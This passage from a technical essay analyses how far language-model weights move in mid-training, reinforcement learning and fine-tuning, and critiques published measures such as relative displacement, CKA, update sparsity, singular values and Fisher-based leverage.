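The totals are odd because Granite's equals its attention figure and Nemotron-H's is lower than the figures for all three of its listed parts. A whole model's relative displacement must lie between the smallest and largest displacements of its parts, so something outside these columns must be lowering the total. It could be the embeddings (the table of numbers that represents each token) or the small normalization vectors that rescale each layer's input. Runwal and colleagues don't say how they computed the total. If they averaged over all the stored arrays, a normalization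 vector that hardly moved would count as much as a large matrix. For Granite, that average would be about 0.19, close but not equal to the reported figure.

Most of Granite's weights are in its MLP layers, so the whole model's displacement is probably closer to 0.3 than to 0.175. The total of 0.175 therefore isn't comparable with the 0.371 that Shiromani measured for Olmo 3. The comparison between the two mixtures is still sound because the figures match for every type of layer.

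The two updates differed in direction, with a cosine of 0.52 for Granite and 0.62 for Nemotron-H. Because the Granite updates have about the same length and a cosine near 0.5, the two mid-trained models are about as far from each other as each is from the base.

Before reinforcement learning, these two models scored almost the same on code and on a group of general tests (66.22 and 66.48), but they were 10 points apart in science. Reinforcement learning on math and code prompts, with no science prompts, widened that gap to 17 points. Science data in mid-training also raised the final science scores of LLaMA-3.1 8B and Mistral-7B by 11 to 13 points when the reinforcement-learning data was held fixed. Runwal and colleagues published no distances for those two models, and no scores for Nemotron-H without science data, so only Granite has both published distances and scores with and without science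 data.

On their project page, Runwal and colleagues attribute the gap in science to the difference in direction. In one sense this must be true, because two updates of equal length from the same base can differ only in direction. But we can't tell how much of the angle came from the science data. Under Adam, much of a weight's movement is close to random, so two runs on the same mixture with the data in a different order would also end up some distance apart. If the cosine between those two runs' updates were 0.55, the science data would explain very little of the angle. A repeat run would show this, but the study doesn't include one.

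The science score also depends on more than knowledge of science. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing should score about 25. The Granite model mid-trained on math and code scored 19.02, and the Nemotron-H base model scored 4.21, which suggests that these models often failed to give a usable answer. In one published example, a mid-trained Granite model invented extra options for a science question, gave the right answer, and then kept repeating the question and answer until it reached the 16,384-token limit. Reinforcement learning penalized repetition and failure to stop, which may partly explain why it raised the science score by 24 points without science prompts. These penalties are less likely to explain the remaining 17-point gap, because both models went through the same reinforcement learning.

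### A short update after a long one

Mid-training moved Granite's weights by 0.175, about 580 times as far as the 0.0003 that reinforcement learning moved them afterward. For Nemotron-H, the ratio was about 370. Yet reinforcement learning raised Granite's average score by 12.3 points, about two thirds as much as the 18.3 points from mid-training.

The training settings predict the difference in distance quite well. The learning rate in mid-training was typically about 110 times as high. Mid-training also had 25 times as many steps, which would multiply the distance by 5 if the steps went in random directions. Together, the two factors predict a distance ratio of about 550.

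Runwal and colleagues call reinforcement learning "front-loaded" because most of the weight movement came in the first 200 to 400 steps. Random steps with the same falling learning rate would produce a similar pattern. By step 400, the attention weights in Nemotron-H had covered 80% of their final distance, and random steps would have covered 89%. Some of Granite's scores, including both code tests, kept improving long after the weights had slowed down.

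Math provided 73% of the average's gain from mid-training, while science provided 64% of its gain from reinforcement learning. The single science test makes up a third of the average, which favors reinforcement learning. If all six tests count equally, Granite's average rises from 8.93 to 32.75 with mid-training and then to about 41.6 with reinforcement learning. The gain from reinforcement learning shrinks to about 9 points, compared with about 24 from mid-training, but is still far larger than a 580-fold difference in distance would suggest.

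More mid-training did not reliably help either. Runwal and colleagues mid-trained the smaller Granite-4 Micro on several amounts of math and code data. Tripling the data from 10.5 to 31.5 billion tokens raised the math score only from 40.2 to 42.4 and lowered the code score from 9.6 to 7.6. They did not publish the distances, but the longer run probably moved the weights farther.

### Reinforcement learning without mid-training

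Runwal and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to the base models. The weights moved about as far as they had after mid-training (0.0004 compared with 0.0003 for Granite, and 0.0002 compared with 0.0003 for Nemotron-H). But Granite's final scores were about 37 points lower in math, 14 in code and 5 in science. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, its score stayed below 1.5, while the mid-trained model reached about 41.

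They conclude that reinforcement learning makes "identical weight changes" from either starting point but succeeds only on mid-trained models. The evidence for identical changes is incomplete because they compared the lengths of the updates and the share of weights changed in each part of the network, but not the updates' directions. We would expect similar lengths from runs with the same learning rates and number of steps.

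The scores don't quite support the other half of the conclusion. Before reinforcement learning, the mid-trained Granite model led the base model by 40 points in math, 9 in code and 7 in science. Afterwards it led by about 37, 14 and 5. Its average lead was 18 points before and 19 after, so reinforcement learning improved both models by about the same amount, and the directly trained model's lower final scores were mainly due to its lower starting point.

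A 5-point gap in science would put the directly trained model at about 46 on GPQA, about 10 points higher than Granite scored after mid-training on math and code and reinforcement learning with science prompts (35.69). If that estimate is right, mid-training without science data was worse for Granite's science performance than no mid-training. The estimate is uncertain because the project page describes the science gains from direct reinforcement learning as minimal, which doesn't fit a rise from 23 to 46. The result also doesn't hold for LLaMA-3.1 and Mistral-7B, where direct reinforcement learning lowered the GPQA score below that of the base model.

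### Between the base and the mid-trained model

To see what happens along the way, Runwal and colleagues built models at intermediate points on a straight line through the weights:

W = W_base + α × (W_mid − W_base) + β × (W_RL − W_mid)

They raised α from 0 to 1 to move from the base model to the mid-trained one, then raised β from 0 to 1 to reach the final model. They tested each model on 200 MATH500 problems that were not in the reinforcement-learning data, with eight attempts per problem.

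Granite's pass rate rose steadily from 17% at the base to 76% after mid-training, and then to 80%. LLaMA-3.1's rose from 3% to 43% and then to 65%. Neither model's performance collapsed at any point along the way, so distance from the base is a good guide to mathematical ability along this line.

Setting α to 0.9 shrinks every entry of the update by a tenth without changing the update's direction or adding noise. This is a much gentler change than dropping entries at random, which ruined WizardCoder at a drop rate of 10%.

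The same weight change can improve one ability and damage another. Mid-training on math and code raised Granite's math score by 36 points but lowered its score on RULER, a test of finding information in long texts, from 59.09 to 6.46 at a length of 128,000 tokens. A merged model with α = 0.85 kept most of the math gain, scoring 42.09 compared with 44.99 for the mid-trained model, but its RULER score rose only to 11.32. Further training of the merged model on long texts raised its RULER score to 42.16.

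Whether mid-training improved Nemotron-H's math score depends on the test. It lowered the model's pass rate on the 200 problems from 66.6% to 61.6% but raised its score on the full MATH500 test from 49.46 to 76.63. The smaller test used a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning and stopped answers at 7,680 tokens, while the full test allowed about 32,000. Mid-training had lengthened the model's median answer from 452 to 1,928 tokens, so the lower limit may have cut off some answers.

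A line between the two mid-trained Granite models would be a better test of direction, because every point on it is about 0.15 to 0.18 from the base, while the science score differs by 10 points between the two models.

### Internal representations

Runwal and colleagues also compared the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They fed 200 texts to two models and averaged the hidden states over each text. This gives two tables, X and Y, with one row per text. They then computed the linear centered kernel alignment (CKA):

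CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if both models arrange the texts in the same way, even if one arrangement is a rotated or enlarged copy of the other.

Reinforcement learning left this arrangement almost unchanged. CKA between the mid-trained and final models stayed above 0.998 in every layer of Granite, LLaMA-3.1 and Nemotron-H, on encyclopedia articles, web pages and math problems. Mid-training changed it more, though the amount varied by model and text. On math problems, CKA between the base and mid-trained models fell to about 0.41 in one layer of Nemotron-H and to about 0.6 in Granite's last layer (the paper gives both 0.63 and 0.55). In LLaMA-3.1, the largest change was on web pages, where CKA fell to about 0.71.

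The small number of texts is a weakness. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the standard formula inflates scores when each row has many more numbers than there are rows. With 200 texts, each a row of 4,096 numbers, two tables of unrelated random numbers would score about 4,096 / (4,096 + 200), or 0.95. The inflation should be smaller for real hidden states, which vary mostly along a few directions, and the score of 0.41 shows that the measure can still detect a large difference. Runwal and colleagues checked their scores by resampling the texts, which measures random variation but doesn't measure the inflation.

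A better check pairs one model's hidden states for each text with the other model's hidden states for a different text. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), this control gave a score of at most 0.00054, using a corrected formula and 25,000 inputs.

Inflation probably isn't the main reason for the scores above 0.998, since an update of 0.0003 should hardly change how a model represents a text. But the same update came with a gain of more than 20 points in science. CKA barely reflected that gain, perhaps because it compared the models on fixed texts, while reinforcement learning changed how they generate their own answers.

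### Did reinforcement learning change only 5% of the weights?

Runwal and colleagues report that mid-training changes more than 90% of the weights and reinforcement learning changes about 5%. IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI’s reasoning power* repeats both figures but omits the 1% threshold used to calculate them. The appendix to Runwal and colleagues' paper gives the shares for Granite at other thresholds.

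| A weight counts as changed above | Changed by mid-training | Changed by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97.9% | 17.7% |
| 0.5% | 97.6% | 12.7% |
| 1% | 96.5% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 94.7% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 79.9% | 0.5% |

A change from one bf16 value to the next falls below the 1% threshold. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, prove that a 0.1% threshold counts a weight as changed exactly when its stored bf16 value changed. If the Granite checkpoints are in bf16, as the training settings suggest, reinforcement learning changed 17.7% of the stored values, and more than two thirds of those changes fall below the 1% threshold.

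Even the 17.7% figure leaves out changes too small for bf16 to record. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect during reinforcement learning on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights. Between consecutive weight synchronizations, about 99.5% of the fp32 weights changed. Converting the same weights to smaller formats reduced the share that changed to 2.4% in fp16 (16-bit, with finer steps than bf16), 0.6% in bf16 and 0.07% in fp8 (8-bit).

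The 5% of Granite's weights that pass the threshold are probably mostly weights that started close to zero. With these learning rates, random steps would move a typical weight by about 0.000009 over the run. That is a change of more than 1% only for weights smaller than 0.0009. If Granite's weights follow a bell curve with a typical size of 0.02, as estimated earlier for Qwen2.5-0.5B, about 4% of them are that small.

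Runwal and colleagues present their 5% as consistent with the 5% to 30% reported by Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. Like Balashov, Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this sparsity to training on text close to what the model already writes. But most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when Zhu, Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate. They also found that over 60% of the stored values in a 1.5-billion-weight model had changed after more than 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

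## Where in the network the weights change

The two mid-trained Granite models moved equally far from their base but in different directions. Researchers can describe such differences in more detail by splitting each weight matrix into separate directions, or by comparing how far different parts of the network moved. Continued pre-training leaves the matrices' singular values almost unchanged and moves some parts of the network much further than others. Researchers need further experiments to determine whether the parts that moved furthest hold the new abilities.

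### Singular values and singular vectors

A weight matrix turns a list of inputs into a list of outputs. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes it as a sum of separate channels:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each channel takes the input's component along a direction v, multiplies it by a singular value σ, and outputs the result along a direction u. The v's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u's. The v's and u's are the singular vectors, and the list of singular values is the matrix's spectrum.

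Here is a 2 × 2 matrix with two possible changes.

| Matrix | First row | Second row | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 0 | 0, 1 | 3 and 1 |
| Every weight 10% larger | 3.3, 0 | 0, 1.1 | 3.3 and 1.1 |
| Outputs turned by 5.7° | 2.985, −0.100 | 0.300, 0.995 | 3 and 1 |

Both changes have a relative displacement of 10%. The first strengthens the two channels without changing their directions, while the second keeps their strengths and changes the directions of their outputs.

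An update is also a matrix, so it has singular values. Its squared length is the sum of their squares, and its rank is the number that are not zero. Suppose update A has the rows (0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2), and update B has the rows (0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, −0.2). Every weight changes by 0.2 in size in both updates, so they have the same length. A has singular values 0.4 and 0, so its rank is 1, and it does not change the output for an input such as (1, −1). B has rank 2 because its singular values are both about 0.28, and it changes the output by the same amount for all inputs of the same length.

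Updates from ordinary training rarely have singular values of exactly zero, so researchers use less strict measures of rank. One is the number of directions needed to account for 90% of the squared length. Another is the stable rank, which is the squared length divided by the square of the largest singular value. The stable rank is 1 for A and 2 for B.

### Continued pre-training barely changes the singular values

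Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026), in *Diffract*, a paper presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, ran experiments on OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights. They took models with 4 or 5 trillion tokens of pre-training and trained them on another 10 or 20 billion tokens of mathematics, instructions, code or web text. The singular values of the weight matrices hardly changed. To find out whether the small changes mattered, Borodin and colleagues combined the new singular vectors with the old singular values:

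W_test = U_new × Σ_old × V_newᵀ

U and V hold the u's and v's as columns, and Σ holds the singular values. The model trained on mathematics scored the same on GSM8K after this swap. The singular values still matter, since shuffling all of them within each matrix reduced quality almost to zero.

Most small updates should behave similarly. To a first approximation, an update Δ changes each singular value σᵢ by the single number uᵢᵀΔvᵢ. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 4,096 such numbers, but its update has 16.8 million entries. If the update's direction is unrelated to the singular vectors, only about 1/4,096 of its squared length changes the singular values. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) found that random updates as large as those of released chat models changed a measure of the spectrum's spread by at most 0.5%.

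The updates in *Diffract* were probably also small. The learning rate started at 4 × 10⁻⁵ and fell to zero, so random steps would move a typical weight of the 1B model by about 0.002. That is less than a tenth of the distance in Code Llama, so the result may not extend to training on Code Llama's scale.

Stable singular values do not distinguish continued pre-training from fine-tuning either, because studies have found them after fine-tuning too. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that restoring a model's original singular values after supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had a negligible effect. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that post-training multiplies the main singular values by nearly the same factor, which preserves the shape of the spectrum.

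In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) took 25 fine-tuning or reinforcement-learning updates that had improved mathematics scores and removed the part of each that changes singular values. In 24 cases the model stayed within 4.3 points of its score with the full update. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in most cases the removed part held about 1% or less of the update's squared length, and removing an equally large random part did no clear harm. In the remaining case, a 1.5-billion-weight model trained to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1, the score fell by 20.3 points. The model wrote "Wait" an average of 172 times per answer, up from 46, and kept changing course without reaching a final answer.

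### Some attention heads move much further than others

An attention layer contains several parallel heads, each with its own slices of four weight matrices. The query and key slices determine how strongly each earlier token counts, and the value and output slices determine what information the head passes on. OLMo 2 7B has 1,024 heads in total.

Borodin and colleagues measured how far each head's singular vectors had turned and how large its update was. Some heads changed a lot whatever the new data, while others changed mainly for one domain, such as mathematics. In their conference slides, they say that a small subset of heads accounts for most of the change. The changes were more even in a model pre-trained on only 20 billion tokens.

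How far singular vectors turn is an unreliable measure of change because it depends on how close together the singular values are. An update with rows (0, 0.001) and (0.001, 0) turns the singular vectors of the original matrix above by only 0.03°, but would turn them by 32° if that matrix had 1.001 and 1 on its diagonal instead of 3 and 1. Borodin and colleagues found the largest turns at narrow peaks in the spectrum, where many singular values nearly coincide. We would expect that from almost any update, whether or not it was related to the new domain. The length of a head's update doesn't depend on how close together the singular values are.

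The change can be concentrated in a few heads even though mid-training was found to change more than 90% of Granite's weights, because that figure counts the weights that moved past a threshold, not how far they moved. If a tenth of the heads moved ten times as far as the rest, they would account for 92% of the squared length of all the heads' updates, even if every weight had changed. Adam makes it likely that most weights change, but some heads can still move further than others if their gradients keep the same sign for longer.

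The comparison also covers only attention heads. The MLPs hold about two thirds of the weights in a 7B model's layers, and they changed too, especially in the later layers.

### Undoing the changes in attention heads

Borodin and colleagues then "rewound" heads, restoring their pre-trained weights and leaving the rest of the trained model unchanged. Rewinding a single head changed the score by less than two points on average. In the 7B model trained on mathematics, rewinding about 15% of the heads raised GSM8K accuracy by up to 4%, and rewinding up to 60% caused no significant loss. The 4% figure may be slightly too high because it is the best point on a curve measured with the same test.

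The released 32B model's GSM8K score still improved with every attention head rewound, so the changes to its heads were unnecessary for its gain on that test, however large some of them were. But in a 1B model pre-trained on only 20 billion tokens, rewinding heads quickly ruined the mathematics score.

The order in which heads were rewound mattered. Borodin and colleagues scored each ranking of heads by the gap between rewinding from its top and rewinding from its bottom, so a random order scores zero. The most successful ranking in the 7B model sorted heads by how much further they moved in mathematics training than in training on ordinary web text, after both sets of distances were rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

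| Heads ranked by | 1B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the mathematics update | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Mathematics length compared with web-text length | 11.0 | 6.0 |
| Effect of rewinding each head alone | 19.1 | 5.0 |

In the 1B model, the length of an attention head's update was a poor guide to the head's importance. Comparing it with the head's update from ordinary text made it about twice as informative, probably because the comparison discounts heads that change a lot on any data. In the 7B model, the three rankings were much closer.

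### What the rank of an update indicates

LoRA made rank a practical concern because its two small matrices limit an update's rank, commonly to between 8 and 64. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with training all the weights of Llama 2 7B. They continued the model's pre-training on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. In separate runs, they fine-tuned it on 73 million tokens of programming questions with answers, or 103 million tokens of mathematics problems, repeating the data up to 16 times. These are the best scores from each kind of run, with LoRA at the unusually high rank of 256.

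| Training | Test | All weights | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training, code | HumanEval | 26.3% | 22.4% |
| Continued pre-training, mathematics | GSM8K | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| Instruction tuning, code | HumanEval | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| Instruction tuning, mathematics | GSM8K | 64.2% | 63.4% |

The singular value analysis covers only the code runs of continued pre-training. After 250 million tokens, the number of directions needed to capture 90% of the update's squared length was already 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank. This number rose with further training. It was higher in the MLPs than in attention, and higher in the middle layers than in the first and last ones.

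Biderman and colleagues did not analyse the instruction-tuning updates, and they warn that those might have a lower rank. The scores are weak evidence of a difference, since a rank of 256 was enough for instruction tuning but not for continued pre-training. But a high-rank update doesn't show that the task requires one, because training may find a high-rank solution even where a low-rank one exists.

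Altaf made the missing comparison on a small scale by training Qwen2.5-0.5B on about 5 million tokens each of instructions, Wikipedia articles and Python code. Another run used the Wikipedia articles with their words in random order. Two further runs applied preference training (DPO) to the instruction-tuned model. One of these swapped the better and worse responses in a random half of the pairs, which left no consistent preference to learn. The table gives both measures as a share of the highest possible rank. A random matrix would score 72% and 44%.

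| Training data | Directions for 90% of squared length | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 54% | 9.7% |
| Wikipedia | 53% | 9.3% |
| Python code | 54% | 9.4% |
| Wikipedia, words shuffled | 44% | 4.2% |
| Real preferences | 54% | 5.3% |
| Half-swapped preferences | 54% | 5.5% |

When the amount of training was roughly equal, instruction tuning and next-token training produced updates of the same shape. A few directions are much stronger than the rest, but hundreds of weak ones together account for most of the squared length, which is why some researchers describe updates as concentrated and others as high-rank.

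The rank of an update did not show what the model had learned. The run on shuffled words produced the most concentrated update, although the model could learn little from that text beyond word frequencies. The two preference runs produced updates of the same size and almost the same rank, but the first model preferred the better response in 65% of unseen pairs and the second in 51%, which is chance level.

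Released models don't show a consistent difference either. At 1.5 billion weights, the stable rank was 19% for Qwen2.5's code model and 5% for its instruction-tuned model. At half a billion weights, the order reversed, with 19% for the code model and 28% for the instruction-tuned one.

### Inputs, outputs and the timing of training

*The Geometry of Learning* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026), earlier titled *Where Pretraining Writes and Alignment Reads*, compared weight updates with directions that have a known role in the network. Every layer of a language model takes its input from a shared running vector, the residual stream, and adds its output to that vector. Query and key matrices read from this stream, and the output matrices of attention and MLP layers write to it.

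For the reading matrices, Ruscio and Thompson took the 50 directions along which the layer's inputs vary most. For the writing matrices, they took the 50 directions that most strongly affect the scores of the possible next tokens. They then calculated

enrichment = (share of the update's squared length in the 50 directions) / (50 / d)

where d is the length of the residual vector. A randomly oriented update would have an enrichment of 1. Across 14 comparisons of base models with fine-tuned or preference-trained versions, the average was 2.08 for reading matrices and 1.10 for writing matrices. Even an enrichment of 2 is a slight tilt, because with d = 4,096 it puts only 2.4% of the squared length in the 50 directions.

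Updates to reading matrices lean towards common inputs, whatever the model is learning, because a matrix's gradient is a sum of products, one per token, of the layer's input and an error signal from later layers. Ruscio and Thompson confirmed this on Pythia-410M by running 128 steps of three kinds of training from the same checkpoints. The enrichment of the reading matrices was 6.9 for continued next-token training, 3.5 for supervised fine-tuning and 3.7 for preference training. The first figure may be inflated because that run used the same Wikipedia text used to define the common inputs.

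The contrast in the earlier title is actually between early and late training. In Pythia-410M, the enrichment of the writing matrices' weights peaked at 2.5 after 1,000 steps of pre-training and fell to 1.3 by the end. Continued pre-training and fine-tuning both happen long after that peak, so this measure gives little reason to expect them to change different parts of the network.

### A near-perfect correlation in a Tibetan model

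In *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2025) continued the pre-training of Qwen2.5-3B on 200,000 Tibetan texts and then fine-tuned it on 50,000 examples, mostly Tibetan instructions and translations. They measured the length of the update in each of 435 components, which they call layers.

| Update | Mean length | Largest length |
|---|---|---|
| Base to continued pre-training | 2.29 | 28.6 |
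| Base to fine-tuned model | 2.33 | 30.1 |
| Continued pre-training to fine-tuned model | 0.358 | 4.07 |

Chen and colleagues rightly call these lengths "descriptive" because the two stages differed in data and amount of training. Continued pre-training used five times the learning rate and, if each text counted as one example, twice as many steps. With random steps, these differences would make its update about 7 times as long as the fine-tuning update, close to the measured ratio of 6.4. The shorter fine-tuning update came with the larger gain in Chinese-to-Tibetan translation. BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, rose from 0.046 to 0.121 in continued pre-training and then to 0.261 in fine-tuning.

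They put more trust in a correlation of nearly 1 between the layer-by-layer changes in the two stages, from which they conclude that fine-tuning consolidated what continued pre-training had built. But they don't specify whether the fine-tuning changes in this correlation start from the base model or from the continued pre-trained one. If they start from the base, they include the whole continued pre-training update:

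base to fine-tuned = (base to continued pre-training) + (continued pre-training to fine-tuned)

The second part is on average less than a sixth as long as the first. In most layers, the sum therefore has nearly the same length as the first part, no matter where fine-tuning changed the weights, so a correlation near 1 between the two lengths would be almost guaranteed.

Measuring from the continued pre-trained model would not solve the problem, because the components differ so much in size. The token embeddings of Qwen2.5-3B contain about 311 million weights, while a normalization vector contains 2,048. If every weight moved equally far, the embeddings' update would be about 390 times as long as the normalization vector's. Two unrelated training runs would both show longer updates in larger components, so their update lengths would correlate strongly. Component size could also explain much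 of the finding that the embeddings and output layer changed most. Dividing the length of each update by the length of the component's starting weights would largely remove this effect.

The correlation also compares only the lengths of the updates, not their directions. But the three updates form a triangle, so we can use their published lengths to roughly estimate the angle between the two stages' updates. If we treat the mean lengths as those of a single layer, the cosine of that angle is about 0.03. If the largest lengths all come from the same layer, the cosine there is about 0.3. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have moved the weights mostly at right angles to the earlier update.

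Measuring weight change from the base model can hide the effect of a later training stage in other statistics too. Measuring from the base of OLMo 2 7B, Ruscio and Thompson found an enrichment of 1.71 in the reading matrices after supervised fine-tuning and 1.70 after the preference training that followed. The preference-training update alone had an enrichment of 2.67. Qi and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing each reinforcement-learning update with the fine-tuning update before it. The two were nearly perpendicular, though in half of the 12 cases the reinforcement-learning update pointed slightly against the fine-tuning update.

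### From location to cause

A search for a new ability can reasonably start where the weights changed most, especially if they changed less there in a control run on ordinary text. But the large change could be a by-product of training, and the ability might depend on smaller changes elsewhere. In the 32B OLMo 2 model, for example, undoing every change in the attention heads did not lower the GSM8K score.

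Where the weights change also depends on which weights the optimizer was allowed to update. Ruscio and Thompson used the same instruction data to train LoRA updates in different groups of matrices, with an equal number of trainable weights each time. Updating all groups reduced the loss on unseen examples by 0.248, updating only the writing matrices reduced it by 0.244, and updating only the query and key matrices reduced it by 0.205. The model could learn most of the task in either group, so finding the update in one group does not show that the model could only have learned the task there.

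Removing a change is a more direct test, but the results can mislead. If the score stays the same, other changes may be compensating for the missing one. If the score falls, the cause may be a mismatch between old and new weights. For example, dropping a tenth of WizardCoder's update left it worse at programming than Llama 2. A stronger experiment would also add the suspected change alone to the starting checkpoint, and compare both results with those for equally large changes in other parts of the network.

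## How much the outputs change per unit of weight change

An update of a given length can change a model's outputs a great deal or not at all, depending on its direction. Shiromani compared trained updates with random ones of the same length. Updates from long stretches of pre-training changed the outputs about as much as random ones did, while one preference-training update changed them more than 20,000 times as much as a random one.

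### Moving the weights without changing the outputs

In an attention head, the value matrix V turns each token's vector into a shorter one. The head averages these vectors, and the output matrix O turns the average into the head's output. The weights in that average don't depend on V or O, so the two matrices affect the result only through their product, VO. For any invertible matrix N, replacing V with VN and O with N⁻¹O leaves that product unchanged:

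(VN)(N⁻¹O) = VO

Here is an example in which N has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), followed by a change to a single weight.

| | Rows of V | Rows of O | Rows of VO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (1, 1) | (3, 2), (1, 1) |
| Rewritten with N | (1, 3), (0, 1) | (0, −1), (1, 1) | (3, 2), (1, 1) |
| One weight changed | (1, 2), (0, 1) | (1.3, 0), (1, 1) | (3.3, 2), (1, 1) |

The eight original weights form a vector with norm 3. Rewriting them with N moves them by 58% of that norm without changing any output, while the single change moves them by 10% and changes the output.

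Tran, Vo and colleagues proved in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) that standard attention allows few such rewritings. Under conditions that ordinary models meet, two sets of attention weights compute the same function only if they differ by a rewriting like this one, a similar rewriting of the query and key matrices, or a reordering of the heads. In a 7-billion-weight model with 1,024 heads and value vectors of 128 numbers, the value and output matrices can change in about 17 million independent directions without affecting the outputs, or 0.2% of the total. Most updates therefore change the outputs, but by very different amounts.

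Two models with identical outputs can also respond differently to further training. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, enlarged some matrices in a 124-million-weight model and shrank the matrices paired with them to compensate. This rescaling barely changed the loss, but after more training the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) was 3.78 higher than that of an unmodified copy. Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, which is too little for an enlarged matrix and too much for a shrunken one.

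### From a weight change to a KL divergence

A language model first gives each possible next token a score, its logit. The probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. Suppose a small update raises the logit of token y by u(y), and write E for the average over tokens, weighted by their old probabilities. Substituting the new probabilities into the definition of KL divergence gives

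KL(old‖new) = ln E[eᵘ] − E[u]

For small u, the first term on the right is approximately E[u] + ½Var(u), where Var is the variance under the old probabilities. The averages cancel, leaving

KL ≈ ½ Var(u)

Swapping the two distributions in the divergence gives the same approximation. Only differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

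Suppose a model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, and an update raises the logit of "yes" by 0.2. The variance of the logit change is 0.01, so the estimated divergence is 0.005, which is within 1% of the exact value. If the probability of "yes" had started at 0.99, the same change would have produced a divergence about 25 times smaller.

For small updates, the logits change in proportion to the weight changes, so the variance is a quadratic function of the update. Averaged over the positions in a text, the divergence is

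KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ = ½ × (sum over all i and j of Fᵢⱼ Δᵢ Δⱼ)

F is the Fisher information matrix. To calculate Fᵢⱼ, one samples tokens from the model, finds the slope of each token's log-probability with respect to weight i and weight j, multiplies the two slopes, and averages the products. A diagonal entry Fᵢᵢ measures how sensitive the outputs are to weight i alone. The off-diagonal entries show whether two weights' effects reinforce or cancel each other.

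Suppose a model has two weights, and F has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. The update (0.1, 0.1) gives a divergence of 0.019, while (0.1, −0.1) gives 0.001. The two updates have the same length and entries of the same magnitude, but the first changes the outputs 19 times as much.

Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026) prove in *SAFE-DRIFT* that, for small enough updates, the error in this approximation is at most proportional to the cube of the update's length. Halving the length of a small update divides the estimated divergence by four and the bound on the error by eight.

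### Leverage and its three baselines

For 7 billion weights, F would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Shiromani avoids building it by calculating the logit changes directly, which takes about as long as running the model three times. Another method is to change the weights slightly and measure the divergence, but when the update is tiny, rounding errors can be larger than the divergence itself. In the worst case, this method overestimated an update's effect 72-fold.

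Leverage is the quadratic form for the trained update divided by its average for random updates R of the same length, at the same checkpoint:

leverage = ΔᵀFΔ / average of RᵀFR

Shiromani uses three kinds of random update:

- An isotropic update draws every entry from the same bell curve. This is the standard baseline, and "leverage" without further description refers to it.
- A tensor-matched update is also random, but each weight matrix or vector moves as far as it did in training. This removes any advantage that the trained update gained by moving the more sensitive parts of the network further.
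- A sign-flipped update keeps the size and position of every trained entry but gives it a random sign. Any remaining advantage comes from how the entries combine.

In the two-weight example, the update (0.1, 0.1) gives 0.019 and its sign-flipped versions average 0.01, so its leverage against that baseline is 1.9.

Altaf shows why the rank of an update should also be compared with a random baseline. By one count of singular values, a fine-tuning update had 97% of full rank, which is unremarkable because pure noise had 99.6%.

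The isotropic baseline still depends partly on how the weights are scaled. Suppose an output depends only on the product of two weights, a and b, which both equal 1. An update to a alone has a leverage of 1. If we rewrite the weights as a = 10 and b = 0.1 and make the update to a ten times as large, the outputs stay the same, but the leverage falls to 0.0002 because random changes to b have a much larger effect. The tensor-matched baseline avoids this problem when the scaling applies to whole matrices. For Shiromani's released models, the two baselines agreed within a factor of 1.4, with one exception, so scaling doesn't explain the large differences between the models.

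### The leverage of released models

Shiromani measured leverage on about 51,000 tokens of web pages, chats, mathematics and code. Tülu 3 and Zephyr are open chat models with 8 billion and 7 billion weights, respectively.

| Update | Relative displacement | Leverage, isotropic | Tensor-matched | Sign-flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 mid-training and long-context extension | 0.371 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
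| The same, plus the end of main pre-training | 0.383 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Olmo 3 supervised fine-tuning, chat | 0.162 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Olmo 3 supervised fine-tuning, thinking | 0.150 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Olmo 3 reinforcement learning from the base, code | 0.0015 | 388 | 442 | 354 |
| Olmo 3 reinforcement learning from the base, general | 0.00064 | 1,508 | 1,630 | 1,226 |
| Zephyr preference training (DPO) | 0.0014 | 378 | 392 | 489 |
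| Olmo 3 preference training, chat | 0.00088 | 6,165 | 5,776 | 1,625 |
| Tülu 3 preference training | 0.00084 | 22,570 | 21,557 | 9,844 |

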